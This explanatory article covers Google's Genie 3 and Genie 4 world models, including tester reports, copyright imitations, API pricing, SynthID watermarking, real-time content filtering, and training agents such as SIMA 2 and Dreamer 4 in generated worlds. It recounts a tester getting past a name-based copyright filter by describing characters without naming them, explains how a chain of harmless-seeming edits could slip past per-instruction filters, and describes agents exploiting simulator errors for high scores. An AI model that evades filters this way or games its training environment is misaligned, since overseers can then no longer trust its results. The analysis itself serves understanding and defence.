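The character description can cover behaviour as well as looks. One sample prompt from Google Labs asks for a cardboard box with two fat legs that walks heavily, never slides, and shoves objects with a head-butt when the player presses the action key. In a game engine, a programmer would have to write rules for each of these behaviours.

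A session lasted 60 seconds. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*, Google said that each session uses a dedicated chip, so a short limit lets more people try the app. Jack Parker-Holder had said that a cluster of chips handles each key press, so a session may use more than one chip.

When the minute ends, the user can download a video of it. The user can also revisit the world, but this only reruns the same prompts, and Google warns that the result may differ.

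### What the first testers found

Jay Peters tested the app for The Verge. In one world designed by Google, Peters rolled a blue ball that was supposed to leave a trail of paint across a snowy landscape. Sometimes the trail was missing when Peters came back to a place, and sometimes the ball stopped painting for no reason. In another of Google's worlds, part of a racetrack turned to grass near the end of the minute.

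The paint more likely went missing because the model failed to find or use the frames that showed it than because its memory window was too short. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, and the whole session lasted a minute, so those frames should still have been available. The test was fair, because Google Labs presents the painting ball as a way to test Genie's memory and suggests footprints in snow for the same purpose.

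Peters also found the delay between a key press and its result frustrating, and worse than in games streamed over the internet. The office Wi-Fi was poor, but the delay persisted after Peters moved closer to the router. The keys sometimes moved the camera but not the character. The worlds had no sound, score or goals.

Google's own list of known problems supports much of this. It includes the delay, the occasional loss of control, characters that sometimes run backwards (which pressing the space bar may fix), and a picture that sometimes darkens as a session goes on. Google doesn't give a cause for the darkening, but small errors building up from frame to frame could explain it.

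### Imitations of well-known games

Peters had more fun making imitations of *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. In the Zelda imitation, the hero, Link, opened a paraglider after jumping, which surprised Peters. He suspects that the model learned this from the many online videos in which players of the game jump and then glide. A second Link also appeared briefly.

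Rivas told The Verge that Genie 3 was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". That statement doesn't confirm that the data included Nintendo's games, but it is hard to see how else the model would have connected that character with that way of flying.

Google had some filters. The app blocked a prompt for a world like *Kingdom Hearts*, a series that mixes Disney characters with those of the game publisher Square Enix, when Peters used the characters' names. Peters then described the characters without naming them. The app drew a preview with close likenesses of all of them, but blocked the playable world. It apparently ran at least two checks, with the later one catching what the earlier one had missed. Blocking names isn't enough on its own, because a model that has learned what a character looks like can draw it from a description.

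When Peters asked why the Nintendo imitations had worked, Rivas replied that the prototype was designed to follow users' prompts and that Google was monitoring it closely. Shortly before the article came out, the app stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*. The stated reason was the "interests of third-party content providers".

The clips were spreading by then. Kotaku joked about the "famously non-litigious Nintendo", and Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) asked when the company's lawyers would act. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that copyright holders were getting some clips removed, but many others stayed online. It expected game companies to struggle because users seemed free to make and post clips of whatever they liked.

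### The fall in game-company shares

Shares in several game companies fell after the launch. Nintendo Life reports that Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, fell as low as $27.80 the next day. Nintendo fell about 8.7% and then recovered part of the loss. According to 3DTested, shares in Roblox, a platform where users build and share games, and the Polish studio CD Projekt Red also fell.

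The fall in share prices is worth taking seriously because Genie can make a playable world without a game engine. Studios normally build on an engine such as Unity or one of their own, but 3DTested notes that Project Genie handles those building blocks itself. If developers can generate a world that people want to play in from a sentence, fewer of them will pay for an engine. Even a moderate chance of that happening in ten years would lower what the shares are worth today, which gives investors a reason to sell now.

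But the product that set off the fall was far from able to replace a game engine. Dylan Becker, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI agreed. 3DTested points out that Genie doesn't build games. Asked for a *Super Mario 64* clone, it produces an impressive copy of the scenery, in which the player can move and look around but has no goals.

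Generating scenery automatically isn't new either. The Stepback's *AI can’t make good video game worlds yet* notes that *Rogue* generated its own levels in 1980, and *Minecraft* does so today. Both follow rules their programmers wrote, so the worlds keep their state and the developers can adjust them. The ability to generate new places easily didn't make game engines unnecessary then, and on its own it probably won't now.

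The companies also faced different risks. Unity sells tools that a world model might one day replace. Nintendo's value rests largely on its characters, and the imitations gave it reason to worry about copying whether or not engines survive, so the fall in its shares is poor evidence about the future of engines. The sell-off is better read as investors' quick guess about a new technology than as a judgment on what Genie 3 could do, and the analysts had the stronger argument about the product itself.

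### Worlds that start on a real street

At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google announced that Project Genie users could start from a real place in Google Street View. Rivas told heise online that users had asked for this in prompts like "take me to New York" or "show me my hometown".

Genie 3 couldn't reproduce real places accurately from a written prompt. With Street View, the user picks a location and a visual style, and Genie generates the world starting from imagery of that location.

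The opening view is therefore much closer to the real place, but the streets beyond it may not be. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 84 metres in a minute, enough to reach a side street that the opening picture doesn't show. Heise online describes Street View as an anchor from which Genie continues generating, which suggests that the model makes up the side street. Such a world could give someone a feel for a neighbourhood, but they couldn't rely on it to learn a route.

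Google began with places in the US and plans to add others. In October 2026, it still listed only US locations that complied with its Street View imagery policy.

A November update let Genie 3 start from a 360-degree panorama, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). A panorama shows what is behind the camera, which the model would have to generate if it started from an ordinary image. The model still has to generate the far side of each building.

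### Genie 4 reaches subscribers

Access to Project Genie widened slowly. In March 2026, *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) still described access as limited to adults in the US. By October, Google offered Project Genie to adult subscribers wherever it sold AI Ultra.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October, when only trusted testers could use it. On 18 November, Google opened it to "eligible" AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan can join a waiting list (らぼまる, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*, 2026).

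The new version of the app adds a community gallery and an agent that helps users design a world through conversation. Genie 3 remains available, and its sessions now last up to three minutes instead of one. 凤凰网 reports that users can also link several Genie 3 worlds.

### What developers get, and what they pay

Google opened Genie 4 to developers through the Gemini API on 19 November (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). The API (application programming interface) lets developers' programs send requests to the model, which runs on Google's computers. Developers can also try Genie 4 in Google AI Studio, a website with an interactive canvas and sample apps.

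According to 凤凰网, which draws on Google's documentation and other news reports, Genie 4 produces 720p video at 24 frames a second with stereo sound. Genie 3 already ran at that resolution and frame rate, so any gain in realism doesn't come from more pixels. The video is always 16:9 landscape. Developers can't change the frame rate, feed in live video or audio, or connect the model to web search.

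The API stops a session at 120 seconds, but the picture and the objects in it are most consistent for the first 45 to 90. This helps to explain why press reports gave the length as two minutes while Google's product page gave it as around one. One minute is the more realistic guide to how long a world stays consistent. The older model now has the longer limit, at least in Project Genie.

Developers can't resume a session after it ends. A studio could save a video of a generated level but couldn't reopen the level later to move a wall. This is another reason to doubt that Genie will replace game engines soon.

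Google charges by the token. Each frame, with its sound, counts as 240 tokens, and a million tokens of video cost $17.50:

$$24 \times 240 \times 60 \times \frac{\$17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$6.05 \text{ per minute}$$

A full two-minute session costs about $12.10, and an hour of play would cost about $363. At that rate, the $250 monthly price of AI Ultra in January would buy 41 minutes. Text and reference image inputs cost $1.50 per million tokens, so a typed instruction adds almost nothing to the price. The 240 tokens are a billing unit and may not match how the model represents a frame internally.

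There is no free tier. Google limits how many sessions a developer can run at once and how many requests they can make in a day. If every request starts one session of the full two minutes, the limits work out as follows:

| Paid tier | Sessions at once | Requests a day | Most play in a day | Cost of that much play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $605 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $3,024 |
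| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | $12,096 |

Google suggests using the API to try out ideas for interactive experiences, visualize spaces, and train robots and AI agents. The prices suit the first two uses much better than training. A designer can test an idea for a few dollars. Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 runs of a simple game to train their early world model. The same number of full Genie 4 sessions would cost about $121,000 and take ten days on the highest tier, though Google's own researchers presumably don't pay these prices.

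Developers also have to end each session explicitly. If a user closes the browser tab, Google keeps generating the world and charging for it until the developer's program sends a command to complete or cancel the session. A forgotten session could cost several dollars.

On a fast connection, a key press takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or 5 to 12 frames, to affect the picture. A typed change takes 1 to 2 seconds. For comparison, Matrix-Game 4.0, running on a single gaming graphics card, responds to a key press in about 0.11 seconds. These figures come from Google's implementation guide, as reported by Unite.AI and relayed by 凤凰网.

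The controls become noticeably jerky if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to Google's data centre and back. Google currently runs the service only from the US. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip of roughly 24,000 kilometres between Sydney and Los Angeles takes at least 120 milliseconds, and any detours or equipment along the way add to that. The delay for a player in Australia could easily exceed 150 milliseconds, even with a perfect home connection.

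### The SynthID watermark

All video and audio from Project Genie carries Google's SynthID watermark, as does the API's output. The watermark changes the pixels and sound too slightly for people to notice, but in a pattern that Google's software can detect.

SynthID relies on neural networks, but a simpler scheme shows how a mark can be invisible and still easy to find. Suppose software adds 1 to the brightness of some pixels and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret random pattern, on a scale from 0 to 255. To look for the mark, a detector calculates

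$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $w_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the pattern. The value of $m$ is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out.

If brightness typically varies by 50 from pixel to pixel, chance moves $m$ by about $50/\sqrt{N}$. For a 720p frame, which has 921,600 pixels, that is about 0.05, so a value of 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If someone crops the frame to a sixteenth of its area, the chance variation rises to about 0.21. This makes the mark harder to detect, but the detector can still find it if it can line up the pattern.

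A watermark helps people find out where a video came from, which could matter if, for example, it shows a flood in a recognizable street. It doesn't prevent harmful content, and it only works if somebody checks for it. A video without the mark isn't necessarily real, because other companies' models don't have to add it.

### Other safeguards, and what real time makes harder

Google bans users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate content. It also mentions precautions for protecting minors and handling uploaded photos of people, but doesn't explain how they work. Users can flag a clip as offensive, report a legal problem or delete their data. Everyone who uses the app must be at least 18.

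Some safety challenges of real-time worlds follow from how the model works, though Parker-Holder and Fruchter didn't name the ones they had in mind. A company can check an entire fixed video before releasing it, and the user only waits a little longer. In a real-time world, a new frame is due every 42 milliseconds. If a filter needs half a second to detect a problem, the user will have seen 12 more frames by the time it stops the session. Holding back every frame until the filter has finished would avoid this, but it would double a delay that can already reach half a second.

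It is also harder to predict from the prompt what will appear. A harmless description of a house might lead to a disturbing scene behind a door that wasn't in the description. Testers can't try every route in advance. Even if a player had only four choices and made one each second, a one-minute session could take 4⁶⁰ different routes, about 10³⁶.

Typed changes create another gap in filtering, because each one may be harmless by itself. A user could ask for a man asleep on the pavement, then for a puddle around his head, and then for the puddle to turn red. A filter that read each instruction separately would probably allow all three, so it would have to judge the resulting scene. Genie 4 takes one or two seconds to carry out an instruction, which leaves some time for this check.

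Speech is harder to check because Genie 4's characters answer the player in real time. Nobody can review a script beforehand, and a filter may not detect an abusive sentence until the character has nearly finished saying it.

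## Agents, robots and cars in Genie worlds

Google DeepMind has presented each Genie model as a source of worlds in which to train and test AI agents. These two uses make different demands on a simulator. Researchers test a fixed agent by watching what it does in a new situation. An agent in training changes in response to what happens, so it also learns from the simulator's mistakes. Most of the published work with Genie is testing, and the only training experiment with measured results took place entirely in generated worlds.

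### SIMA in Genie 2 and Genie 3

SIMA is a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "Go to the campfire", in 3D video games. It sees the same screen as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse. It needs no coordinates or other hidden data from the game, so it can also play in a Genie world, which has no such data.

For Genie 2, Parker-Holder and colleagues started from a generated picture of a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue. They told SIMA to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another, while Genie 2 generated the frames. They also gave SIMA instructions such as "Go up the stairs" in the cave with three doorways.

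The two-door test is well designed because both runs start from the same image and only the instruction changes. But an agent that chose a door at random would get both runs right a quarter of the time, and Google published clips without a success rate. A failure would also have been hard to interpret, since SIMA might have misunderstood the instruction or Genie 2 might have failed to keep the door in the scene. The researchers also used SIMA to test Genie 2. They told SIMA to turn around and to go behind the house, to see whether Genie 2 kept the scene consistent.

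Genie 3's longer consistency let SIMA pursue goals that take more steps. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 does not know the agent's goal. If $g$ is the goal, the agent and the world take turns as follows:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid x_{1:t},\, g), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $c$ is the description of the world. The goal appears only in the first expression. If it also appeared in the second, Genie 3 might make the goal easier to reach. For example, an agent looking for a bakery could find one on any street, because the model had learned to make pictures match the text it receives.

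Leaving out the goal doesn't completely remove this problem, because the agent's movements still hint at the goal. In most videos, someone who walks straight up to a door then opens it, so a model may open the door for an agent that never pressed the right key.

Hafner and colleagues took precautions against this in Dreamer 4, where one transformer both predicts the world and chooses the agent's actions. They prevented the frame-predicting part from reading the task. They also trained that part on ordinary stretches of play, because a selection rich in successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

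### SIMA 2 practises in Genie 3

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that can also process images. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training it on recordings of people playing, then on tasks where software could check whether it had succeeded. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games. In those environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as human players.

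None of this training used Genie. SIMA 2 could still find its way to particular places and objects when the team placed it in photorealistic urban and natural Genie 3 worlds. The team reports this result qualitatively, without a success rate.

The researchers then let SIMA 2 learn from its own attempts. They developed the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably achieve.
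2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The researchers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process.

The original SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

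The team split a set of Genie 3 worlds and tasks into urban and natural groups. SIMA 2 practised in the urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in the natural ones, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Gemini scored the attempts as before. In ASKA, Gemini had also invented new tasks as practice went on, but the team doesn't describe it doing so in the Genie 3 worlds.

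Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural worlds. SIMA 2 had not practised in any forests, so it must have learned something more general than the layout of particular streets, perhaps how to search a scene or when to stop. The SIMA Team calls this the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, one that can generate any kind of environment.

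The judge is one of the result's two weak points. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the judge's scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but it will still make mistakes, and these matter most when the agent fails often. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks, and the judge passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It then passes 18 successes and 8 failures, so 31% of the attempts it passes are failures. If the agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, that share drops to 3%.

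The team had a second check in ASKA. They guided the improved agent through the game's own sequence of tools and buildings, and it built a shelter within an hour. ASKA's software determines whether a player has built a shelter, but a Genie 3 world keeps no such record, so a judge must rely on the video alone.

The other weakness is that training and testing both took place in Genie 3. If Genie 3 tends to put whatever the text prompt mentions near the starting point, an agent that learned to search nearby would improve in the forests as well as the streets, but not in a real town. Most of the tasks also involved navigation, which suits Genie 3 better than handling objects.

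### Waymo's driving simulator

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has put Genie to the most practical use so far. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3 and generates what a Waymo car's sensors would detect on an imaginary drive (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars use lidar as well as cameras. A lidar sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after time $t$, the object is at a distance of

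$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reflection that takes 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a 3D picture built from dots.

Genie 3 generates only video, so Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data in the form Waymo's sensors produce. Waymo doesn't explain how it did this. Its cars record camera images and lidar data at the same time, so it probably used those recordings to teach the model which lidar data matches which image.

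Starting from Genie 3 helps because it learned from a very large and varied set of videos, not just driving. According to Waymo, most driving simulators of this kind learn only from a company's own road data, which rarely includes tornadoes or elephants. The further training carries Genie 3's broader knowledge over to lidar. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

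The rarest scenes are the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a simulated rainy street with its recordings of real ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of an elephant. The simulated camera and lidar data also have to match. If the camera image shows the elephant 20 metres away and the lidar point cloud puts it at 30, the car could react to a mismatch that would never occur on a real road.

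Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can replay a recorded drive with the car doing something different, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the roads and traffic lights, add other road users and decide how those behave.
- **Language.** They can type a change to the weather or time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

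Generated video has the clearest advantage over stored geometry when a drive is replayed differently from how it was recorded. A Gaussian splat of a street is accurate near the route the car took, but it has gaps in areas the cameras didn't capture. The Waymo World Model fills these gaps with plausible scenery, which keeps the picture intact, but a parked van it generates behind a corner may not have been there.

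The answers to such "what if" questions also depend on the other drivers. If the Waymo car goes ahead instead of giving way, the approaching driver might or might not brake. When engineers set that driver's behaviour, the simulation shows what would happen if their assumption were true, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the scene comes from a real recording. A more efficient version handles longer scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane.

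Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the simulated sensor data match real data, or whether a car that fails in the simulator would also fail on the road. Waymo may well have made such measurements, since simulation is central to its safety work, but outsiders can't judge the simulator without seeing them.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of another driving simulator, shows how such simulators can be checked. It tested driving software inside a generative world model, on 90 events from real drives, and ran two checks on the simulator itself. In the first, the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path and completed all 90 events. In the second, the software planned a route from real camera images and from the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision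 to go or stop was the same on 99.0% of frames.

The first check shows that the simulator rarely makes good driving fail. With no failures in 90 independent events, the true rate of these false alarms is probably below about 3%. But the check doesn't show that bad driving fails as it should, which matters more for safety. A simulator that let cars pass through each other unharmed would also pass this check. In these simulations, the other road users also followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, so they couldn't brake or swerve to avoid it.

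### A robot plays checkers in Genie 4

Google has also combined Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a large general-purpose model, to generate a scene of a humanoid robot playing checkers. Hadsell and colleagues explain that Argon writes a detailed, multi-step plan, which Genie 4 receives as text captions while generating the scene. They say this opens up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

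In this experiment, unlike in SIMA's tests in Genie 3, the simulator is given a description of what is supposed to happen. SIMA had to press the right keys to reach a door, whereas a caption here might describe the robot picking up a black piece and moving it one square diagonally, and Genie 4 would draw a robot doing that. A real robot needs commands for each of its joints, and has to adjust them many times a second as the piece slips or its arm sways. The captions don't include these commands or adjustments, and Genie 4 generates a movement that looks right.

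The demonstration can therefore show that Argon breaks a game into sensible steps and that Genie 4 can turn them into a coherent scene, but not that a real robot could pick up a piece. Popular AI likewise warns that such demonstrations don't establish how a robot trained in these worlds would perform outside them. The quality of the checkers is also unclear, because the product page doesn't say how many games Argon planned or whether every move was legal.

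Two other experiments with Argon show the gap more clearly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Argon steering robot hands in video from Gemini Omni until five Scrabble tiles spelled "ARGON". At each of 33 steps, Argon wrote a short instruction and looked at the resulting frames before writing the next one. The prompt required Argon to state which parts of the table become empty when an object moves, which is unnecessary with a real table.

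In the other experiment, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and had to put drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. It first built a model of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine, and practised balancing on three legs there. Then the real Spot stepped on the pedal and dropped the can in. MuJoCo calculates forces and contacts from explicit equations, so Argon could practise the part of the task that is missing from a caption. Rao shows only one demonstration, but it used a real robot and so provides a kind of evidence that the checkers game can't.

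Robotics is still one of the Genie team's main aims. In the interview with heise online, Jack Parker-Holder said that robotics teams were still working on basic control, such as grasping any object or walking on any surface. He sees the greatest potential for world models in the next stage, when robots have to understand how people behave in unpredictable situations. Genie's ability to generate varied scenes would help with that, but the task also requires simulating several independent characters, which Google lists as a weakness of both Genie 3 and Genie 4.

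### Why training magnifies a simulator's errors

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, warns that a model can do well in open-loop tests, where it continues a recording, but drift badly in closed-loop use. In closed-loop use, an agent reacts to each new frame and the model has to respond to the agent.

Training adds a further problem, because an agent that searches for high scores will find the places where the simulator is too generous. Suppose 100 versions of an agent would each succeed 50% of the time in reality. The simulator's estimate for each version is typically off by 10 percentage points, as often too high as too low. If researchers test one version, they will usually see a figure between 40% and 60%. If they pick the version with the highest score, they should expect to see about

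$$50\% + 2.5 \times 10\% = 75\%$$

because the largest of 100 random errors is, on average, about 2.5 times the typical size. The chosen version still succeeds only 50% of the time in reality. With 10,000 versions, the expected winning score is about 89%, and the real rate is still 50%.

Training has a similar effect to choosing from a list like this, since it keeps shifting the agent towards whatever scored well. In Ha and Schmidhuber's generated Doom, for example, controllers learned to move in ways that made fireballs vanish. A longer search makes the problem worse, and the problem can't be detected from a high score inside the simulator. A simulator good enough to test a finished agent may therefore not be good enough to train one.

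### Dreamer 4 and the test outside the model

Hafner and colleagues' agent, Dreamer 4, is the best example of how to deal with this. It had to find diamonds in Minecraft. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. The agent could learn from recordings of people playing, but it could not practise in the game itself.

The training had three stages. First, the world model learned to predict Minecraft video from the players' actions. Next, the agent learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, in imagined sequences that each began from a recorded moment.

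In the last stage, training compares how well each imagined sequence turned out with how well the agent had expected it to. It puts moments that turned out at least as well as expected in a set $D^+$ and the others in $D^-$, then minimizes

$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

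Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $N$ is the total number of moments. The first term makes disappointing actions less likely, and the second makes successful ones more likely. The third uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the agent's policy close to $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the policy it had learned by imitation. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3.

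The third term helps keep the agent from exploiting the world model's errors. Suppose an odd movement makes the model produce free iron, and human players make that movement 1% of the time. Raising its probability to 50% gives a divergence of about 1.6, whereas raising an ordinary action from 40% to 50% gives about 0.02. The agent can still improve on the players, but the penalty for the odd movement is about 80 times as large. The formula also ignores the size of a gain, which helps because a huge imagined reward then has no more influence than a small one.

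Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real Minecraft, in 1,000 hour-long games set in randomly generated worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The agent found diamonds in only about seven games, so its true success rate could be from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

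The most useful comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice. Both versions used the same recordings and world model, and both played the real game. The practised version succeeded more often and reached each milestone faster, with larger improvements on the harder milestones. These gains suggest that the agent did not mainly learn to exploit errors in the world model, since that should have left its results in the real game the same or worse. The agent in Genie 1's CoinRun test, by contrast, never practised in a generated world.

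Dreamer 4 had an easier task than an agent in Genie would have, because its world model learned from recordings of the same game the agent would later play, including the mouse and keyboard actions. Genie 3 covers far more kinds of scenes, but Hafner and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison of Minecraft world models because its controls were limited to the camera and one general "interact" button.

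A similar test of Genie would still be possible, because the SIMA Team already tests its agents in ASKA and Minecraft, where software can check whether they completed a task. The researchers could give one copy of SIMA 2 extra practice in Genie 3 worlds, leave another unchanged, and compare the two in those games. They have reported gains from practice in Genie 3 only when testing in other Genie 3 worlds.
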